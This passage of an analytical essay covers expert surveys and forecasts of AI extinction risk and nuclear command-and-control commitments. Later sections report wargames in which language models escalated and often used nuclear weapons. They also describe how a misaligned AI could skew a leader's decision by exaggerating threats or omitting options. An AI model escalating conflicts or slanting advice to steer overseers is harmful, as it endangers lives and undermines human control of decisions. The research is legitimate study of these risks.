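The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, it called for the prevention of human extinction by AI to become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that the statement was meant to help "open up discussion".

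O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the hundreds of signatories included senior executives at Microsoft and Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio first, then Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It also listed philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and specialists in pandemics. LeCun again did not sign, and told journalists a few weeks later that fears of AI taking over the world were ridiculous.

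So many people could sign the statement because it committed them to very little. Altman and Hassabis could sign it and keep training larger models, and Hinton could sign it without saying how to deal with China. The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the risk at 50% could sign in good conscience, and so could someone who put it at 0.5%, since a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 40 million deaths.

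The word "alongside" also does not make the three dangers equal. The signatories agreed that AI belonged in the same class of priorities as pandemics and nuclear war, but not that extinction from AI was as likely as either, or that governments should spend as much on preventing it. The press release's headline blurred this distinction by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

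Governments prepare for nuclear war with early-warning systems, treaties, permanent staffs and regular exercises, and for pandemics with laboratories and stockpiles. If AI belonged beside these risks, it would presumably need similar preparations. This was awkward for military planners because the statement did not specify what those preparations would be or whether the armed forces should have any part in them.

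### What the researchers answered

The extinction statement shows only what its signatories think. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to find out what ordinary AI researchers thought by surveying them with much the same questions as the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the largest round, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025.

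The survey team started with the about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023 they offered each person $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on extinction would not affect whether they took part. Of those reached, 2,778 (15%) replied.

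Nearly all the respondents answered a general question. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent in a large subset then received one of three more direct questions. The basic version concerned the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another concerned the same outcomes when they resulted from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third limited the basic question to the next 100 years.

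| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

None of these questions asked about extinction alone, though many people have quoted the 5% as a chance of extinction. The direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment, so they measured something close to existential risk in Bostrom's sense. It is unknown how much of the 5% represents the chance of everyone dying.

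The 2022 round was smaller. It surveyed a random half of the authors at two of the same conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. The median answer to the basic direct question was again 5%, and the mean was 15.7%. For the question about inability to control AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 20.5%. Answers to the general question changed more. The median stayed at 5%, but the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

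In 2022 the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date had moved up to 2047. But the typical estimate of the chance of disaster barely changed, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about what such machines would do rather than when they would arrive.

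The 2022 figures became famous in a misleading form. In a New York Times essay in March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of the more than 700 academics and researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. The question with a median of 10% had gone to only 162 people. The larger 2023 survey removed much of this problem, because 661 people answered the same question and the median was again 10%.

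Respondents largely disagreed with the pause letter. When AI Impacts asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. The typical respondent in 2023 thus saw a small chance of catastrophe and wanted more work on preventing it, but did not want the field to stop.

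### How a median of 5% becomes a mean of 16%

The same replies can support a headline of 5% or one of 16%. Suppose ten researchers answer the basic question as follows:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median, or middle of the list, is 5%, because the fifth and sixth of the ten answers are both 5%. The mean is the total, 164, divided by ten, which is 16.4%. Four of the ten answers were 10% or more.

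If the most worried person changes their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean drops to 10.4%, but the median remains 5% because it depends only on the middle answer. Since probabilities cannot fall below zero, an answer near zero can lower the mean only slightly, while a high one can raise it a lot. The real answers were lopsided in this way. On the basic question, the middle half of them spanned 19 percentage points.

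Whether the median or the mean is better depends on its use. The median describes a typical researcher. A planner who cannot tell which researchers to believe, and so gives each an equal chance of being right, should use the mean, which is then the planner's own probability of the outcome. Someone who suspects that the highest answers were not serious has a reason to prefer the median. Neither figure describes a consensus, and a newspaper that prints only one leaves out the most important result, which is how much the researchers disagreed.

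### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half were superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

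The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. They treated a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
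| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Even so, the superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity, though they thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would make sense if a nuclear war killed enormous numbers of people but left survivors in many places, whereas a hostile AI might go on looking for them. The superforecasters have no reputation for alarm, and their extinction estimates give some support to the comparison in the 2023 statement.

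These medians came from small groups, and the AI specialists' median is especially uncertain. Grace and colleagues report its 95% confidence interval as 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%.

### Why argument changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups together on good predictions. After four months, with long discussions in mixed teams and money for persuasive arguments, the gap on AI was still wide.

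A follow-up in April and May 2023 helps to explain why. The organisers brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it. After weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. But their views of the next few years were fairly similar, and both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would turn out very badly for humanity over the next thousand years.

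Much of the disagreement was about what to assume before looking at the details. Sceptics started from the facts that people are numerous, scattered and adaptable, that big changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect, and that earlier predictions of doom had failed. They wanted strong evidence before giving extinction within a lifetime more than a tiny probability. People who were concerned started from the prospect of building something more capable than humans, which has no precedent, and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. New facts about the latest AI model do little to settle which starting point is right.

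Small disagreements about separate steps can also multiply into a large one. Two people might both give a 90% chance that very powerful AI will exist by 2100. If one thinks there is a 5% chance that it would then escape control, and an 8% chance that such an escape would kill everyone, the combined risk is about 0.4%. If the other puts those last two figures at 20% and 17%, it is about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the tournament's gap between superforecasters and AI specialists without either person holding an extreme view on any step. Even if the two came to agree on one step, much of the gap would remain.

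### Forecasts nobody can score

Forecasting contests ordinarily reward people for being right. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Also, nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

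Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence that the more worried forecasters were wrong. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance, and a specialist who put it at 3% gave survival a 97% chance. An observer who initially trusted the two equally should, after seeing humanity survive, raise the chance that the superforecaster was right from 50% to just under 51%.

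The organisers tried to get around this by also asking participants to predict each other's answers, since those predictions could be checked at once. This method rewards people for understanding what good forecasters think, but a forecast can match everyone else's and still be wrong. The organisers also asked many questions with short deadlines, hoping that people who did well on these would be more reliable about 2100.

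By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, everyone had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The probabilities they had given to the progress that actually took place were as follows:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
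| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The specialists were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they follow, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

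Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their worry about extinction were all close to zero, so the scores did not help answer the question the organisers cared about most. The superforecasters' error still matters, because anyone whose low estimate for 2100 depended on AI advancing slowly should have raised it by 2025. Those who expected powerful AI to arrive but remain controllable had less reason to change their minds.

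### Who answered, and who did not

The response rate was 15%, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. On the basic question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. In the worst case, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower probability, only about 7% of the researchers contacted (47% of 15%) would have held the more worried view.

Grace and colleagues checked for such a bias by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. These differences do not seem to have affected the result much. The median answer to the basic extinction question was 5% in both industry and universities. Respondents with more than 10,000 citations were about as likely as everyone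 else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Only about 10% of respondents had previously thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so committed campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample.

These checks make a large bias less likely but cannot rule one out, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not answer. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on reducing AI risk, paid for the project. That is a reason to examine the questions closely, which the researchers made easier by publishing the full survey and the anonymised data.

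A self-selected audience can produce very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people attending a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, whom the organisers asked a version of the basic question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. Some of the difference may come from slightly changed wording and from the great deal of progress in AI during the more than two years between the surveys, but the attendees had also chosen to spend time on the subject. The 2023 survey tried to avoid this kind of self-selection by sending vague invitations and offering $50 for taking part.

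Results from other surveys of the period also varied. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 language-technology researchers, of whom 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That survey reached only about 5% of its target population, so the objection to the AI Impacts surveys applies to it even more strongly.

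### What the wording does

In the table of 2023 results, respondents gave a median probability of 10% to disaster through loss of control of AI, but only 5% to disaster from AI in general. This is logically inconsistent, because the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the groups were large and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably makes it seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

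The forecasts of dates had worse problems. The 2016 survey's gap between "every task" and "every occupation" remained in 2023, when the combined forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Respondents who were given dates and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of machines that could do every task 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for dates put it 17 years away.

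The public can be even more sensitive to the form of a question. In work connected with the tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would mean very little.

Grace and colleagues thought that technical training and familiarity with numbers might protect their respondents from such a large effect. They also pointed out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave a median answer of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. If 5% were a careless way of writing "very unlikely", careful thought should have lowered it. This argument is only moderately convincing, because worry may be what made people think about the subject. AI Impacts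 could have tested this directly by giving some researchers the examples of rare events, but did not do so in these rounds.

The direct questions, asked in several ways and in two years, always produced medians from 5% to 10%. This is good evidence that a typical researcher at the time did not consider the danger negligible. The surveys give little reason to choose 5% over 2% or 10%, however, so they are most useful for rough comparisons.

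### Is building AI the right kind of expertise?

Machine-learning researchers know how neural networks behave and how quickly the networks have been improving. Extinction also depends on how governments would respond, how well power grids and supply chains would hold up, and how hard it is to kill every human being, and the researchers have no special knowledge of these things.

Even within their own subject, the researchers' forecasts varied in accuracy. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for leading mathematics journals, but AI systems were doing so by 2026. Their combined date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved by 13 years in the fourteen months before the survey. A method whose results change that much so quickly cannot be very precise, although ChatGPT was a large enough surprise to justify revising a forecast.

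The obvious alternatives also have weaknesses. Superforecasters have good habits, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, but in this case there is no similar event to look up, and they were the group most surprised by AI's progress. Military planners know a good deal about mass destruction and how command systems fail, but neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the tournament included them as a group.

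The tournament's nuclear and biological specialists come closest to filling that gap. They gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with a confidence interval from 1% to about 4%. This is much closer to the AI specialists' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. So people who understood weapons of mass destruction did not find the idea absurd after studying it. But they had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity, and may have been more worried than their colleagues from the start.

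### The charge of distraction

Some of the sharpest criticism in 2023 came from researchers who thought AI was already doing serious harm. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the faults of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other listed co-authors. Within days, the four published a reply. They objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from the companies selling them. They wanted governments to address worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. When the extinction statement appeared two months later, other critics added that executives had an interest in discussing distant disasters, because rules about those would cost them less than rules about their current products.

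The charge contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs. One is about motives. Critics had good reason to suspect executives who warned of extinction while racing to build stronger systems, but less reason to suspect Hinton, who had given up his job at Google to speak. The warning could also be true whatever the motives of the people who gave it.

AI Impacts found no sign among researchers of the other claim, that concern about extinction crowds out concern about everything else. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, and the share was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. The respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, were thus also worried about many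 of the harms the critics wanted them to worry about.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the claim on the public, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made readers more concerned about that threat, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Governments are a harder case because ministries and military staffs have a limited number of people who understand AI and must decide what they work on. In May 2023 the Pentagon's two most senior digital officials were talking about disinformation and staying ahead of adversaries, so concern about extinction had not yet displaced much else there.

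## Nuclear launch, where planners accepted a limit

The United States, Britain and France promised in August 2022 that people would stay in control of nuclear weapons. That was three months before ChatGPT came out, and the Pentagon's digital officials were worrying about ChatGPT by May 2023. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have since made similar statements, so nuclear launch is the clearest case of governments limiting what their armed forces may let AI do. How strict the limit is depends on which part of the launch process it covers.

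### From the sensor to the launch order

The American NC3 system is the best documented. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and can spot a large missile about a minute after it takes off. Radars on the ground pick it up later, when it rises above their horizon. Planners want both because a fault that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar too. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado then judge whether the attack is real, how big it is and where it is heading.

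If they think it may be real, the president joins a conference call with senior commanders, hears the options and decides. Nobody else has to agree. The president proves their identity with codes from a card, and a command centre sends the missile crews a short coded order. The crews compare it with codes they keep in a safe, and at least two people must act together to launch.

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Detection, assessment and transmission use up much of that time. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them might have ten minutes or less to decide. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate from submarines, which an enemy can't easily find.

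Computers have helped with the early steps since the Cold War, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer proposals would use machine learning to find patterns in sensor data, predict equipment faults, detect network intruders or draft options for commanders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could process information faster for leaders but that a human must always make the decision. It is unclear how much of this is already in service. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* described militaries as rapidly bringing AI into all their operations, "potentially" including NC3.

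### Why a person at the end may not be enough

In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov distrusted the system partly because it was new, and an officer who had watched it work perfectly for ten years might have believed it.

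A calculation shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm only once in ten years, or about one day in 3,650. If the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 275 times as likely to be false as real. Yet the officer on duty will have seen the system give the right answer every day of their career. Automation bias is especially dangerous here because a more reliable system gives people less practice at doubting it.

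Time pressure makes this worse. A president with ten minutes to decide can't examine how a neural network reached its conclusion, and neither can the officers giving advice. AI could in principle give leaders more time to think by sorting sensor data faster, but they may lose that time if both sides speed up their forces. The Federation of American Scientists warned in May 2026 that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to correct. It called for independent review of "nuclear-adjacent systems", tests of how people use them, and logs that investigators could check afterwards.

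### What governments have promised

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if the system needs a person to select and authorise the target. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine but doesn't have to approve its actions. The Arms Control Association has collected most of the main commitments listed below.

| Date | Government | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever use it makes of AI | Defence AI strategy |
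| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Working paper for a treaty conference |
| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for such actions, including decisions to end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi |
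| December 2024 | United States | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Section 1638 of the annual defence law |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear weapons decisions to remain under human control | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment to play "a decisive role" | National report for a treaty conference |
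| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National report for the same conference |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. It also endorsed the document from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which repeated the language of August 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), 60 countries signed it, including the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia, the other two permanent members of the Security Council.

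The word "informing" covers the warning and assessment that come before the president's decision, where a bad AI system could do most of its damage. The Biden–Xi wording leaves out these steps, so it would allow a government to let AI interpret the satellite data, declare an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave final approval. Even human "control and involvement" in informing a decision doesn't rule AI out of those steps, because officers could be involved by reading what the AI produced.

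None of these commitments is a treaty. A new president can replace a Nuclear Posture Review, and a working paper is not binding. Section 1638 is in a statute, but Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, using "should" and attaching no penalty. It also covers carrying out the president's decision, not the information behind it. A stricter bill introduced in 2023, which would have banned spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, did not become law.

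American officials tried to get other countries to make the same promise. In February 2023 they put it into a draft declaration on military AI, but the version other governments endorsed that November left it out. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. Biden and Xi made their affirmation six months later. By July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no active talks on how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

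### The nuclear powers and the UN vote

In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on a UN General Assembly resolution to turn the separate promises into a common demand. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the resolution, member states demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not on their own initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they were carrying out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

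The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records that the full Assembly passed it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. No nuclear-armed state voted for the text, although most of them had already accepted its central idea.

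France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western powers, gives one reason for voting no, which is that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also repeats their promise to keep human control of every action critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, so a wish to let machines launch missiles does not explain their votes. They may also have disliked the request to explain themselves to other countries, though they did not say so.

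Russia's objections went further, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. He also thought the subject belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The argument about definitions has some force, because a government that counts a person reading an AI summary as "human control" has promised much less than one that requires the person to check the radar data. But Russia could have responded by seeking to negotiate definitions, and instead it asked other delegations to vote no.

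Some countries without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland voted in favour but complained that one paragraph mixed up ordinary computer problems with weaknesses particular to AI. Switzerland also thought the paragraph might exaggerate by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states that "still elected to turn their back".

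The split remained a year later. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

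### China, Russia and the "Dead Hand"

China has said little beyond the affirmation of November 2024. In a white paper on arms control a year later, it wrote that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and "ultimate responsibility" could describe a commander who answers for a machine's decision afterwards.

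Russia's position is harder to judge because it has the system that comes closest to automatic retaliation. Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985. Soviet engineers built it because they feared that an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order a response. The journalist David Hoffman describes the procedure in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could activate the system in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test its link to the high command. If there had been explosions and it could not reach the high command, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

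Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it, so Perimeter is semi-automatic and still requires a person to act. But the junior officers in the bunker would be following a procedure, cut off from everyone who could tell them what had happened. This amounts to human control "at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership", as Russia put it in its 2026 report, only if activating the system in advance counts as the decision.

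One of Perimeter's designers, Valery Yarynich, defended it as a safeguard. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch at once. So automation can reduce the pressure for a hasty launch, but it also creates another way for things to go wrong. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. There is no public evidence that it uses modern AI.

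### Does the Pentagon have its own rules?

In September 2025 Politico reported that Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Federation of American Scientists, believed the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. Such guidance would be more specific than the promises in the table. It would have to set out, for example, whether an AI system may contribute to an attack assessment, who tests it, and whether officers must look at the original sensor data before accepting its conclusion.

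The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not do this, because it does not cover warning software. Section 1638 states a principle but gives no procedure for applying it. No detailed guidance has become public since Wolfsthal spoke, although classified guidance may exist. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still argued that governments needed to turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

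### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have meanwhile been putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes the best-known early experiment. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in how to behave. In each game, eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

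All five models escalated, often in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and they tended to build up their arms. They rarely used nuclear weapons. The raw version of GPT-4 was the most violent, and its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it". Militaries would not use that version, but the result suggests that a model's restraint depends heavily on its later training.

These models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. New Scientist reported that the models played 21 games and that in 95% of them at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Strategic attacks, which aim at an enemy's homeland, were rare but did occur. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often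 than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

In Payne's games, conflict accelerated when both sides found each other's threats credible, which contradicts the basic deterrence idea that credible threats keep the peace. He also found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real nuclear decisions allow so little time.

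Twenty-one games is a small sample, so if 20 of them involved nuclear use, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The larger uncertainty is whether those conditions resemble a real crisis. The models' only information about the situation came from their instructions, and nobody would die from a bad decision. Their training data also included a great deal of fiction and strategic writing in which crises get worse, because peaceful settlements make less interesting stories.

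Small changes in the set-up can alter the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The paper also shows that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame, and concludes that calls to restrict these models in national security work were premature. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a calmer adviser, but it also means that a careless or hostile user might produce a more aggressive one just as easily.

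People escalate in wargames too, so the models' results should be compared with those of human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models agreed with the experts on many choices, but they could be more aggressive, and their behaviour changed significantly with the scenario. The experiment did not include a decision to launch nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to judge whether experts would have used them as often as Payne's models did.

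No government is known to have proposed letting a chatbot command its missiles, so Payne's 95% is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. The experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders receive. Staff officers can already use language models to generate possible courses of action, and a model that never suggests backing down would narrow the choices that reach a leader. This would not break any of the promises in the table, because a person would still decide.

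### A fear of AI or a fear of accidents?

There is a strong case that the limit owes little to AI. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons date from the 1960s, and the Soviet Union refused to make Perimeter fully automatic when computers were far less capable than a modern phone. France, Britain and the United States call their commitment "long-standing". Leaders also have a selfish reason to like the limit, because a president who lets a machine decide gives up the most important power of the office. On this view, governments promised not to do something they had never wanted to do, and mentioned AI because people were asking about it.

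But in August 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that shrinking decision times meant the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied the next month that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the department, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. His job was to spread AI through the armed forces, so his exception is good evidence that the Pentagon's specialists saw a particular problem with the technology. The timing and wording of the formal promises also suggest this. They began in 2022, a year after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended one, and the British and American texts specifically mention AI.

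The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Planners had always feared an unintended launch, and they came to see unreliable AI as a new possible cause of one. The dangers that states listed in the UN resolution were malfunctions, hacking, automation bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. These are all faults of a tool, so a planner could accept every item on the list while thinking that warnings about misaligned superintelligence were nonsense.

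If governments had feared AI in the way Hinton or Bengio does, they would probably have extended the limits further back along the chain from sensor to launch order. A misaligned system could influence the president's decision without any authority to launch, by exaggerating a threat in an intelligence summary or leaving the option of waiting off a list. The broadest promise refers to "informing" decisions, which gives governments a basis for addressing this risk, but none has published rules for doing so.

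## Superintelligence enters American strategic planning, 2024 to 2025

The promises about nuclear launch treated AI as a tool that might malfunction. From late 2024, American officials and advisers also began to write about AI that could match or surpass people at everything. Within fourteen months, a president issued a national security memorandum on the most advanced models, a congressional commission called for a crash programme to build AGI, and Congress ordered the Pentagon's leaders to plan for it. Most of these people were chiefly concerned with China. Some also worried about losing control of AI, and the two concerns conflict because a country hurrying to compete has less time for safety.

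### The memorandum of October 2024

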